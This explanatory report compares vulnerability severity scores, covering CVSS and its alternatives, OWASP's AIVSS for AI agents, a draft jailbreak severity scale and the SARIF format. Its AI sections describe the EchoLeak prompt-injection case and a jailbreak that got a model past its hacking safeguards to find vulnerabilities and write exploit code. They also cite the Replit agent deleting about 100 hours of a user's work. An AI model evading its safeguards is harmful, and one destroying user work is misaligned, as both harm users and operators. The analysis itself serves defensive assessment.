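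Cross-site scripting, the most common weakness in the 2025 Top 25, caused similar trouble. In the "stored" kind, the attacker's code sits on a web page and runs whenever someone visits. CVSS's guidance is that the visit counts as user interaction, and 58 percent of participants agreed. Wunder and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything up to 0.2 is very poor. The result was 0.02. (By the same guidance, putting a question to Copilot would presumably count as interaction as well, which is an argument for the lower EchoLeak scores.)

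The Scope metric had the worst results. For every vulnerability where the researchers tested it, about 60 percent of participants chose "unchanged" and 40 percent chose "changed", whichever was correct. Most people seem to give a habitual answer regardless of the facts.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their vulnerabilities again, mixed in with two new ones. Of these participants, 68 percent changed at least one severity rating. Each person had two chances to change, so the share of individual ratings that moved to a different severity band was lower, at 43 percent (51 of 118). Wunder and colleagues had also picked hard cases for the repeat. Two of the four were missing precautions rather than true vulnerabilities, such as a server that reveals its version number. Ratings of randomly selected cases would probably have been more consistent. Even so, these were professionals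 rating common types of problem, and it's hard to call a measurement reliable if the same person gets a different result nine months later.

Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference, but people who consulted the official documents while scoring gave more correct answers. Only about a quarter did so, and around 30 percent had never read them. A typical assessment took five minutes.

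Some participants also chose metric values to produce the score they wanted. One wanted a low score for a minor problem and got it by entering "physical" as the attack vector, although the attacker needed no physical access. The resulting CVSS vector doesn't describe the vulnerability accurately, so anyone who relies on the individual metrics gets false information.

### Arithmetic on words

Even if everyone agreed on the eight answers, it would still be unclear why the formula has the form it does. Mell and colleagues note that the CVSS specification gives no reason for the constants, the value of each answer, or the fifteenth power.

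In 2014 and 2015, members of FIRST's CVSS working group took a set of real vulnerabilities, wrote a vector for each, and labelled it with one of five severity levels. The group then hired mathematicians to find an equation that would put each vector into the right range of scores. They could not find one that always worked, so the specification allows for a deviation of up to 0.5 points. The formula's odd constants therefore come from fitting a curve to expert opinion. This is a legitimate way to build a formula, but nobody else can repeat the exercise because FIRST never published the data.

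The best-known criticism of the formula comes from Carnegie Mellon University, whose CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) has handled vulnerability reports for decades. *Time to Change the CVSS?* (Spring, Hatleback and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up to the same group's 2018 paper, objects that the answers to CVSS's questions are ranked categories. "High" is worse than "low", and "low" is worse than "none", but the ranking doesn't specify by how much. The formula nevertheless assigns numbers to the categories, multiplies and adds them, and reports the result to one decimal place. Wunder and colleagues quote the 2018 paper as saying that the formula was not "empirically or theoretically justified".

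The numeric values CVSS assigns to its categories affect which vulnerability gets fixed first. Take two vulnerabilities that anyone on the internet can exploit without an account or any help, with unchanged scope. One exposes all of a system's secrets and does nothing else, and scores 7.5. The other does some damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, each rated "low", and scores 7.3. If the value of "low" were 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second would score 7.6 and rank above the first, even though the order of the categories and the facts about both vulnerabilities would be the same. The order of the two scores is therefore meaningful only if the choice of 0.22 is justified, and the specification doesn't justify it.

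Art Manion, a co-author of the critique, had contributed to CVSS and belonged to its working group, according to the slides *Desperately Seeking Severity* (Manion, 2017). Jonathan Spring, the critique's lead author, later helped with the most serious attempt to test the formula, by Mell and colleagues.

That test used 66 vectors, which together cover 90 percent of the vulnerabilities in the NVD. Twelve experts from the CVSS working group compared them in pairs and said which was more severe, and whether the difference was large. A voting procedure merged the twelve rankings into one. Mell and colleagues then looked for the set of scores that fitted this ranking and was closest to the real CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most.

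So the formula reproduces its maintainers' opinions quite well, and Mell and colleagues conclude that people can safely use it without understanding it. This puts the measurement objection in proportion, since the formula adds an error of around a tenth of a point, while two disputed judgements moved EchoLeak's score by 1.8. The test can't show that the maintainers' opinions are right, and the vote doesn't show how far the twelve experts disagreed. The result is evidence against the charge that the formula is arbitrary, but it doesn't address whether severity, as CVSS defines it, is the right thing to measure.

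### Version 4.0

In version 4.0, FIRST replaced the formula with a method described in its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). FIRST sorted the roughly 15 million possible vectors, including those with information about threats and the user's own systems, into 270 groups of similar severity. Experts compared vectors that represented the groups to rank the groups from least to most severe. They also decided where in this ranking each severity band, such as "medium" or "high", begins. FIRST then spread the groups in each band over the scores available there, such as 7.0 to 8.9 for "high". A small adjustment to the score separates the vectors within a group.

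To score a vulnerability, a calculator works out its group from six features:

- how easily an attacker can reach the system
- how complex the attack is
- the damage to the vulnerable system
- the damage to other systems
- whether attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability
- how much the user needs secrecy, integrity and availability

It then looks up the group's score in a table and applies the adjustment.

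This answers part of the Carnegie Mellon objection, because scoring no longer involves multiplying "low" by "none". The final score still looks like a quantity, but it is a position in a ranking. A vulnerability with a score of 8 isn't twice as severe as one with a score of 4, and an average of several scores, like the one in MITRE's Top 25, is still hard to interpret.

Version 4.0 also drops the Scope metric. Analysts instead judge the damage to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately, which should be easier than deciding whether a boundary counts. User interaction can now be "none", "passive" or "active", as Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* lists them. Visiting a page with stored malicious code is passive, and so, presumably, is asking Copilot an ordinary question. These changes address two of the three metrics that gave Wunder and colleagues' participants the most trouble.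 But there are now eleven base metrics instead of eight, so analysts have more to disagree about. Wunder and colleagues tested only version 3.1, so their study doesn't show whether people score more consistently with 4.0.

Scores from the two versions are not interchangeable. The NVD's judgements on EchoLeak give a score of 7.5, but carrying them over directly into version 4.0 gives 8.7. A company that fixes everything above 8 would treat EchoLeak differently after switching versions.

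### Do high scores pick out the vulnerabilities that attackers use?

Many companies use CVSS to decide what to fix first, which makes sense only if high-scoring vulnerabilities are more dangerous. Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested this by treating the score as a medical test and exploitation as the disease. They checked which of 49,599 vulnerabilities from the NVD were among the 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. A score of 6 or more counted as a positive result. The scores came from CVSS version 2, which had a different formula but measured much the same things.

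CVSS scores were better at flagging exploited vulnerabilities than at ruling out those without a known attack. Of the exploited vulnerabilities, 79 percent had a high score. Of those without a known attack, only 44 percent had a low score, and the other 56 percent were false alarms.

Attackers may prefer certain kinds of vulnerability, so Allodi and Massacci also drew random samples that matched the exploited vulnerabilities in the type of damage they do. They did the same for vulnerabilities with a published proof of concept (code that demonstrates an attack) and for those in exploit kits (ready-made attack tools that criminals sell). The table gives the share of each sample that Symantec had seen in attacks.

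| Sample | Score of 6 or more | Score below 6 |
|---|---|---|
| NVD | 5% | 1.4% |
| Published proof of concept | 11.8% | 1.3% |
| Exploit kits | 81.7% | 20% |

In the NVD sample, vulnerabilities with higher scores were three to four times as likely to be exploited. On this evidence, *CVSS: Ubiquitous and Broken*, a later critique, goes too far in claiming that scores have no correlation with exploitation. But 95 percent of the higher-scoring vulnerabilities had no known attack. Allodi and Massacci estimate that fixing by score alone reduces risk by about 3.5 percentage points, and compare this with seat belts, which cut the risk of death in a crash by 43 percent.

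The exploit kit figures are less impressive than they look. Criminals add a vulnerability to a kit because they expect to use it, so we would expect most of those vulnerabilities to turn up in attacks. Only ten vulnerabilities in that sample had low scores. Symantec's data also leaves out most attacks aimed at a single organisation. An intelligence agency that breaks into one ministry may never trigger an ordinary antivirus program, so some of the vulnerabilities counted as false alarms were probably exploited.

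The results were weak partly because one part of the score, ease of attack, hardly varied. Nearly every vulnerability got between 8 and 10 out of 10, whether or not anyone had exploited it, so this part of the score couldn't separate the dangerous vulnerabilities from the rest.

The other reason is that exploitation is rare. In November 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported a finding by VulnCheck that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded vulnerabilities. The share had barely moved, although the year's total had more than doubled. At that rate, attackers would exploit 1,400 out of 100,000 vulnerabilities. If CVSS still performed as it did in 2013, a company that fixed everything with a score of 6 or more would fix about 56,000 vulnerabilities, around 50 for each exploited one among them, and would still miss about 300 of the 1,400.

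### Severity and risk

In reply to these criticisms, FIRST says the base score was never a measure of risk. According to FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document*, the score reflects the characteristics of a vulnerability that stay the same over time, and assumes the "reasonable worst case" across different users. CVSS has separate, optional metrics for whether anyone is attacking and what a particular company stands to lose. The threat metrics (called "temporal" before version 4.0) cover such things as whether working attack code exists. The environmental metrics cover the user's own situation, such as how important the affected computer is.

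Temporal metrics lower EchoLeak's severity from "critical" to "high". Microsoft's full vector includes three of them: no known attack code, an official fix, and a confirmed report. In version 3.1, these multiply the base score by 0.91, 0.95 and 1 respectively, which reduces it from 9.3 to 8.1. The record still displays 9.3, and most of the coverage used that score too.

FIRST's reply is correct about what the base score means, and the people at Carnegie Mellon agree with it. Their complaint, reported in TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, is that too many organisations use base scores to determine their risk. Of the users whom Wunder and colleagues surveyed, 59 percent used CVSS to set priorities, but only 55 percent used either of the optional scores at work. About 70 percent wanted to use at least one of them, so ignorance isn't the main problem.

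Organisations rely on the base score in large part because the other metrics take more work. The base score comes with the vulnerability record, while the environmental metrics require someone to know what each computer does and how much it matters. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, points out that this takes time and resources that organisations might prefer to spend elsewhere. The software maker can't do this work for them, because it doesn't know whether its product runs a hospital's intensive care unit or displays a cafeteria menu. Threat information also goes out of date, so someone has to keep checking it.

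Rules are another reason organizations rely on base scores. In 2019 CISA ordered federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities in systems exposed to the internet within 15 days if CVSS rated them critical, and within 30 if it rated them high. The payment card industry's 2018 standard required merchants to have no vulnerabilities with a base score above four. Such rules are crude because they ignore differences between organizations' systems, but that also makes them easy to enforce. An auditor can check a base score in seconds, but would have to trust the company for an environmental score, which the company has an interest in keeping low.

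When deadlines depend on scores, disagreements between analysts have practical consequences. If EchoLeak had been in software that agencies installed themselves, Microsoft's score would have given them 15 days to fix it and the NVD's score 30. Most of that difference would have come from a metric that people rate about as consistently as they would by flipping a coin.

FIRST tried to make the base score's limits more visible in version 4.0. A score from the base metrics alone is now labeled CVSS-B, and a score that also uses threat and environmental metrics is labeled CVSS-BTE. When FIRST released the new version, it described threat intelligence and environmental metrics as crucial for accurate scoring, Naraine reported in SecurityWeek. If a user leaves these metrics out, the calculator assumes the worst for each, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*. This default is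 cautious, but it gives a company that never fills them in scores that are too high almost everywhere, which makes the scores little use for deciding what to do first.

Spring and colleagues also object that CVSS measures only damage to information and computers, a flaw that more diligent users could not fix. As Wunder and colleagues summarise the point, CVSS has no good way to record that a vulnerability in a medical device could kill someone. Version 4.0 partly addresses this with optional safety metrics, but the base score still leaves safety out.

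### Other ways to decide what to fix

Several other systems try to answer the questions that the base score doesn't. They differ mainly in what they produce.

| System | What it produces | Result for EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS | A severity score from 0 to 10 | 9.3 (Microsoft) or 7.5 (NVD) |
| EPSS | The probability of exploitation in the next 30 days | 7.2 percent in November 2026 |
| SSVC | A decision about how urgently to act | Depends on the user |
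| CISA's exploited list | Yes or no | No known exploitation |
| CWSS | A score for a weakness in a program's code | None in the public record |

FIRST also manages EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability. Its statistical model learns from past attacks which features of a vulnerability tend to precede exploitation, and it updates its estimates every day. People can check these estimates against what happens later. If attackers go on to exploit about 7 percent of the vulnerabilities with an estimate of 7 percent, those estimates were accurate. Nobody can test a severity score of 9.3 this way, because severity can't be observed directly.

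According to GCVE, EchoLeak's 7.2 percent was higher than the estimate for 94 percent of all vulnerabilities, which is another sign of how rare exploitation is. The estimate is also strange, because Microsoft had fixed the only copy of the service more than a year earlier. There was nothing left to exploit, and EPSS apparently doesn't account for this. EPSS also doesn't measure damage. A 5 percent chance of an attack on a hospital's drug pumps deserves more attention than a 20 percent chance of an attack on a photo app, but EPSS alone would rank the photo app higher.

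SSVC, or Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, is the Carnegie Mellon group's own alternative to CVSS. It uses a decision tree instead of a formula: an analyst answers a short series of questions, and the answers lead to a decision. In CISA's version, the questions are whether anyone is exploiting the vulnerability, whether an attacker could automate the attack, whether the attacker would gain partial or total control, and how much essential services and public well-being depend on the product. The possible decisions are "Track", "Track*" (watch more closely), "Attend" and "Act".

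The three triage judgements CISA added to the EchoLeak record are its answers to the first three questions. Because CISA knew of no exploitation, the decision could not have been "Act", whatever the answer to the last question. A user can see which answer produced the decision and disagree with it, which is much harder with a CVSS score of 9.3. SSVC still depends on human judgement. CISA rated EchoLeak's technical impact as "partial" on the day of publication, according to the change history on Genevois Informatique's CVE site. Three days later it recorded "total", which is the rating now in GCVE's record.

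SSVC is designed to let different organisations reach different decisions about the same vulnerability, which makes it less convenient for a regulator or a customer who wants one answer for everybody. CVSS has moved a little towards SSVC. CERT/CC has rebuilt version 4.0's severity bands as an SSVC-style decision table without numerical scores, which was easy because version 4.0 was already based on a lookup table.

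CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities is the simplest of the alternatives. CISA adds a vulnerability if it has a CVE identifier, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and users can do something about it. A small company with no security staff can work through the list, which avoids nearly all the false alarms that CVSS produces. But a vulnerability doesn't qualify until somebody has been attacked, and the victims have to notice and tell someone, so a quiet attacker can keep it off the list for a long time. The catalogue works best as a minimum list of what to fix, with EPSS or SSVC used to prioritise vulnerabilities that aren't on it yet.

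MITRE designed CWSS, the Common Weakness Scoring System, to score unfixed weaknesses in a program, for example when a code scanner has found 500 possible mistakes and the programmers have time for 50. A company can use it before anyone has found a vulnerability or requested an identifier, so it doesn't compete with CVSS. But few people outside the company need to see the scores, so there has been little pressure to agree on CWSS. Even MITRE uses average CVSS scores to measure severity in its Top 25 list of weaknesses, because thousands of public records already contain CVSS scores.

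## Severity scores for AI agents and jailbreaks

A flaw in a program that only prints reports can get the same CVSS base score as the same flaw in an agent that can read a database and email its contents to a competitor. CVSS has no good way to score a jailbreak, because a model that answers a question it should refuse may not have leaked, altered or stopped anything. In 2026, OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) tried to fix the first problem by adding an agent's abilities to the CVSS score, and Anthropic and its partners drafted a separate scale for jailbreaks.

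### How AIVSS works

Version 0.8 of AIVSS came out on 19 March 2026 (Huang, 2026, *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). An analyst must start with a CVSS version 4.0 base score. OWASP rules out version 3.1 because version 4.0 records damage to other systems separately, and an agent often has access to many of them.

The analyst then scores the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors. The last column of the table shows one reasonable set of scores for Microsoft's Copilot at the time of EchoLeak.

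| Factor | Scores 0 if | Scores 1 if | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A human approves every action | The agent acts alone in live or critical systems | 0.5 |
| Tools | It has read-only tools or none | It has broad, powerful tools | 0 |
| Language | It accepts only structured input | Ordinary language directly drives its plans and tools | 0.5 |
| Context | It ignores its surroundings | Broad information about its surroundings drives its decisions | 1 |
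| Non-determinism | The same input always gives the same result | Results vary widely and guardrails are weak | 0.5 |
| Opacity | Logs explain every action | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It remembers things between sessions | 0.5 |
| Identity | It always uses one account | It can take on other roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It works in a complex group of agents | 0 |
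| Self-modification | It can't change itself | It can change its tools or write and run code | 0 |

All ten factors have equal weight. The score follows in two steps:

uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The uplift fills part of the gap between the CVSS score and 10. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, 0.97 if a working demonstration or detailed walkthrough exists, and 0.5 if there is no known exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent protections, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. By default, the threat multiplier is 0.97 and the mitigation factor is 1. OWASP gives demonstrations nearly the same multiplier as real attacks because many attacks on agents are ordinary sentences, which a criminal can reuse without programming.

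In one of its examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant, which then gives inaccurate answers. The CVSS score is 2.1, but the agent's factors add up to 6.5. The uplift is 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97 = 4.98, which raises the score to 7.1 and the severity from low to high.

OWASP treats a jump like this as a sign that the company should restrict the agent, for example by shortening its memory, rather than concentrate on patching the flaw. This is useful advice that the company couldn't get from a CVSS score. If the company reduced the factors from 6.5 to 3, the score would fall to 4.4.

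### EchoLeak in AIVSS

Copilot's factors in the table add up to 3.5. Applying the NVD's judgements on EchoLeak to CVSS 4.0 gives a base score of 8.7. With the default multipliers, the uplift is 1.3 × 0.35 × 0.97 = 0.44, which brings the AIVSS score to 9.1 (critical).

Tool access is probably the most debatable of the ten factors. Read-only tools score 0, but the whole danger in EchoLeak was that private documents could be read, so an analyst could reasonably enter 1 instead. The next table shows the results of changing this judgement and three others, one at a time.

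| Change | AIVSS score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1 | Critical |
| Tool access scores 1 instead of 0 | 9.3 | Critical |
| No known exploit, instead of a demonstration | 8.9 | High |
| Asking Copilot a question counts as user interaction | 8.1 | High |
| Copilot's protections count as partial, instead of weak | 7.6 | High |

The agent factors can raise the score least for vulnerabilities that CVSS already rates as severe. Even if all ten factors went from 0 to 1, a score of 8.7 would only rise to 10.

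The other three judgements are open to dispute. Aim had demonstrated the attack, but Microsoft recorded that there was no known attack code. The rubric's terms for weak mitigation ("ineffective") and partial mitigation ("incomplete") both fit the protections that the attack got past. If an analyst chose the lower option for all three judgements, EchoLeak would score 6.3, which is medium.

The 7.6 in the last row is also below the CVSS score of 8.7, which OWASP calls the "baseline risk floor". The mitigation factor applies to the whole score, including that floor, so it can affect the result more than everything the analyst said about the agent.

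### Almost everything is severe

OWASP rates seven of its ten worked examples as critical and three as high. CVSS rated three of the same vulnerabilities as medium and one as low. OWASP's scores are high partly because the examples are dramatic, but also because its formula pushes scores upwards.

Seven of the ten agents have factors that add up to at least 7.5. With the default multipliers, every flaw in these agents scores at least 7.3 and is therefore rated high or above. This applies even to a flaw with a CVSS score of 0, meaning it does no damage. A rule that stops the calculation when the CVSS score is 0 would fix that case, but a nearly harmless flaw would still be rated high. A company that runs a powerful agent needs to know which flaws can wait, but under AIVSS they would all appear urgent.

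OWASP warns that the distance between two scores has no fixed meaning, that nobody should average them, and that users should compare severity bands instead of decimals. This is sensible, but the formula adds up ranked categories and multiplies the result, which the Carnegie Mellon group objected to in CVSS. Equal weights are also a strong assumption, since moving from no memory to long-term memory adds as much as moving from read-only tools to control of industrial equipment. Comparing bands doesn't avoid the problem either, because EchoLeak's scores of 8.9 and 9.1 are in different bands.

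Disagreement between raters may be a bigger problem. The worked examples don't follow the rubric consistently:

- Persistence is about how long an agent keeps its memory. In an example about missing logs, the agent scores 0.5 because the gaps last until someone fixes the defect.
- A full point for self-modification requires an agent that can change its tools or control flow, or write and run code. An agent that merely looks things up in a poisoned database gets the full point.
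- Some examples score what the agent can do, while others score only what matters for the attack. An agent with a compromised software library gets 0 for language because the attack doesn't use language.

If the rubric's creators apply it this loosely, other analysts will probably disagree widely on scores. They may also count the same precaution twice, because strict guardrails can lower both the non-determinism score and the mitigation factor.

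AIVSS handles deployment context better than the CVSS base score. The same flaw gets a higher score in an agent that controls a water plant than in one that drafts blog posts. But this means a software maker can't publish one score for all its customers, because they often decide which tools an agent gets and what it may do without approval. Each customer has to do the scoring, as with CVSS's environmental metrics.

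### The Fable 5 export controls

AIVSS can only score a vulnerability that has a CVSS score, so it would have been little help in June 2026, when the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how severe a jailbreak was.

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that uses Anthropic's models to secure software. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

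The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had then identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) while the model was still offline, quotes how each side described the finding. Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that rested on verbal evidence. The administration called it a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". The two sides were answering different questions, since Anthropic described how much the jailbreak unlocked and the administration described who reported it.

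Anthropic then tested other models. Three less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak had allowed only routine defensive work. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often.

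The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the public got access again the next day. According to CNAS, no government had used such powers to restrict an AI model before.

Anthropic's tests are good evidence that Amazon's finding was minor. But Anthropic chose and ran them while its newest product was off the market. CNAS also mentions reports that several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, but the published comparison covers only what was in Amazon's report.

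### The draft jailbreak scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below. An analyst scores a jailbreak on four axes:

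- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different offensive tasks the jailbreak works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack.
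- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

The sum of the four scores determines the level. If the capability gain is 0, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, so the draft has the zero rule that AIVSS lacks. Analysts may raise the level, for example if no fix is likely soon, but they may not lower it.

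The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability in very widely used logging software, which became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find it that month, so a jailbreak that got a model to find it would have been severe. A jailbreak that produces the same behaviour today is rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

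This makes a CJS level unlike a CVSS base score, which should stay the same over time. A CJS level means little without a date and a list of the tools the analyst compared. The rule against lowering a level presumably applies only within one assessment, because the Log4Shell example implies that a finding's level can drop later.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would have scored at or near 0 for capability gain, and quite possibly CJS-0 overall. Capability gain is the only axis that can end the scoring by itself, and Anthropic had based its defence on it. The axis may still be sound, because taking Fable 5 offline protects almost nobody if attackers can get the same help from a free model.

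But capability gain measures only what one jailbreak adds. As every company's models get better at hacking, the tools it is compared against improve too, so the same output gets a lower severity level even though attackers are more dangerous. A government may reasonably care about the total danger as well as one model's contribution to it.

A shared scale probably would not have prevented the shutdown either. The government acted three days after the release and reviewed the evidence with Anthropic over the following two weeks. The capability gain is a guess until somebody has run the comparison.

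### Adding up the axes

Like AIVSS, the draft adds ranked scores together, but here the addition may be justified. If one jailbreak is twice as useful to each attacker as another and reaches twice as many attackers, its expected harm is roughly four times as great. On a logarithmic scale, where each step multiplies the quantity by the same factor, adding scores is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. A sum of four scores could therefore track expected harm quite well.

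Adding the scores only works if a step on any axis multiplies the danger by about the same amount. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit" but offers no evidence that the steps are equal. If they aren't, a jailbreak that lets a few experts do enormous damage could get the same total as one that lets many novices do slight damage. The option to raise a level is a sensible safeguard, but it also brings back the kind of argument the scale was supposed to settle.

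Because discoverability affects the score, a jailbreak scores higher if a researcher publishes it than if they report it privately. This makes sense as a measure of urgency, but it gives an impatient researcher a reason to publish. A company also can't be sure that nobody else knows a privately reported technique. CNAS notes that the UK AI Security Institute found a broad jailbreak of GPT-5.5 within six hours of starting its tests, so a second capable team might not need months to rediscover a technique.

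### Who sets the level

CNAS proposes four axes. Three of them, "universality", "unlocks" and "diffusion", are close to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth, "depth", measures whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long agent task. The CJS draft has no such axis, which seems a real omission because a long attack by an agent can do much more than a single answer. The CNAS axes also cover dangers other than hacking, such as biological weapons.

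The bigger difference is that CNAS wants the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency to do the scoring, through a permanent process. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, judge its severity and choose a response to match, from a patch to cutting off public access. This would have supplied the independent test that was missing in June. But CNAS proposes no levels or weights, so two officials could agree on all four axes and still disagree about what to do.

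Companies currently make most of these judgements themselves. The non-profit FAR.AI tests models for many AI developers before release, and its head, Adam Gleave, co-wrote *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* about the experience. The essay complains that companies listen to reports but contest their severity and set the timetable for updates on their own.

Everyone involved has an interest in the severity level. A low level saves the company urgent work and bad publicity, while the finder gets more recognition from a high one, and usually more money if there is a bounty. A high level also helps officials justify restrictions they have already imposed.

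Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July 2026, doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to an organisation such as OWASP. Its author discloses being a founding member of AIVSS, so the recommendation isn't neutral either. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so moving the scale to OWASP would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

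In the article's worst case, every company and regulator invents a different scale, and this has partly happened. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the score from 0 to 10 used by the AI security group 0DIN, which combines measurements of how much prohibited content a model produces. Software can calculate this score, so it should be more consistent than human judgement. But the amount of prohibited text doesn't show whether it gives an attacker anything new, because a model can produce pages of it that any library holds.

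In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own jailbreak rating. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the rating covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. These are close to the first three CJS axes, so at least the large companies seem to be converging.

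### Scores read as risk

The CJS framework rates a technique without considering where someone uses it. Resilient Cyber points out that jailbreaking a customer service chatbot is very different from jailbreaking an agent with access to a company's live systems, even if the technique is identical. The draft leaves whoever runs the agent to account for that difference. Resilient Cyber expects most organisations not to do so, because they didn't do the same for CVSS.

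Both schemes also make it easy to treat the score as a measure of risk. OWASP suggests that a committee use AIVSS scores, together with its own judgement, to class agents as high, moderate or low risk and decide how much review each needs before release. But the scores contain little information about how likely an attack is. Only the threat multiplier reflects real attacks, and it gives a vulnerability under active attack 3 percent more uplift than one that has only been demonstrated. The CJS axes for weaponisation and discoverability come closer to measuring likelihood, but they cover how easy an attack would be, not whether anybody wants to carry it out.

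According to Resilient Cyber, the US government recently replaced the federal repair deadlines that depended on CVSS with SSVC's decision trees, through CISA directive BOD 26-04. OWASP is also working on an SSVC method for agents, to complement AIVSS.

### What nobody has measured

OWASP and Anthropic support their schemes with worked examples, but neither presents a study in which independent raters score the same cases, or a comparison of scores with later attacks. The lower limit of 0.67 for AIVSS's mitigation factor is provisional. The project chose it by consensus and plans to calibrate it when companies report data.

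A study of rater agreement would be fairly cheap and could apply the method Wunder and colleagues used for CVSS to ten agent flaws and ten jailbreaks. The best time to run it is before companies or regulators attach deadlines to the scores, because definitions are much harder to change afterwards.

Testing whether severity levels predict jailbreak misuse is harder. Researchers could check CVSS scores against records of real attacks because security companies see attacks on many customers' computers, but evidence of jailbreak use is usually in the AI company's private logs. AI companies also fix the worst jailbreaks first, so a jailbreak correctly rated as severe might be little used because it was fixed quickly. A fair test would need company data on how often people tried each technique before and after the fix.

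### Separate scales

Some of the confusion comes from using one number to measure three different things. A vulnerability score describes what could happen if someone exploited a flaw in a product, and helps the maker decide what to repair. A jailbreak score describes what a technique adds to attackers' abilities, so it changes as other tools improve. A record of realised harm describes who lost what and whether they got it back. The three cases show that any one of these measures is a poor guide to the others.

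| Case | Vulnerability | Jailbreak | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | High or critical on most scorings | None | None documented |
| Amazon's report on Fable 5 | None in the CVSS sense | Very low, if Anthropic's tests were right | None documented |
| Replit deletion | None, since there was no attacker | None | About 100 hours of work |

The Replit agent case is the only one in which the AI's behaviour did documented damage, but it has no score on the first two scales. AIVSS requires a CVSS score, so it can't rate the case either, although the agent had many of the abilities that AIVSS counts as dangerous.

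A scale for realised harm would need facts that are often missing. Kumar and colleagues recorded bands of financial loss in their registry but left them out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. Harm also depends on the setting. *Beyond CVSS* (Barlow, 2026) compares hateful text in the marketing for a children's book with the same text on an internal company page. Barlow's employer, the bug bounty company Intigriti, sells a service that rates security findings with CVSS and safety findings with a table agreed with each customer. A table that suits one customer can't support comparisons between companies. A public scale would have to rely on measures that outsiders can count, such as people hurt, money lost and time until recovery.

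The best argument for a single scale is that a company has one team to fix everything, and that team needs one list in order of urgency. But the order varies by company, so it doesn't have to be part of the public score. A company can still get one list by feeding all three ratings into its own decision tree, without filling in any that are blank.

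## SARIF and other exchange formats: which were adopted and why

SARIF is a format for exchanging the findings of static analysis tools, which look for mistakes in a program's code without running it. Many companies use several of these tools, and each tool used to have its own output format. A shared format removes the need for converters, just as CVE's shared list removes the need for mappings between vulnerability databases.

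### One finding in SARIF

Suppose a scanner checks the home router whose connection test lets an attacker add a second command. The scanner's SARIF file is a JSON file containing one or more runs, each covering one use of one tool. A run lists the tool's name, version and rules, which are the kinds of mistake the tool looks for. One rule might have the identifier R01, a short description, help text and a default level of "error". The milder levels are "warning" and "note".

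In SARIF, each finding is called a result. This one refers to rule R01, has a message for the programmer, and gives the location as line 42 of diagnostics.c, where the router runs the command. To show how an attacker's text could get there, the result can include a code flow, which lists the steps through the program. At line 10 the software receives the address that the user typed, at line 25 it pastes the address into a command, and at line 42 it runs the command.

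The result can also link to CWE-78, the class for this mistake. SARIF treats CWE as a "taxonomy", an outside list that a file can refer to. OASIS's *SARIF & CWE*, a 2021 mailing-list exchange, mentions preliminary SARIF versions of CWE and candidate versions of lists from OWASP and NIST. The committee still had to decide who would host and maintain these versions.

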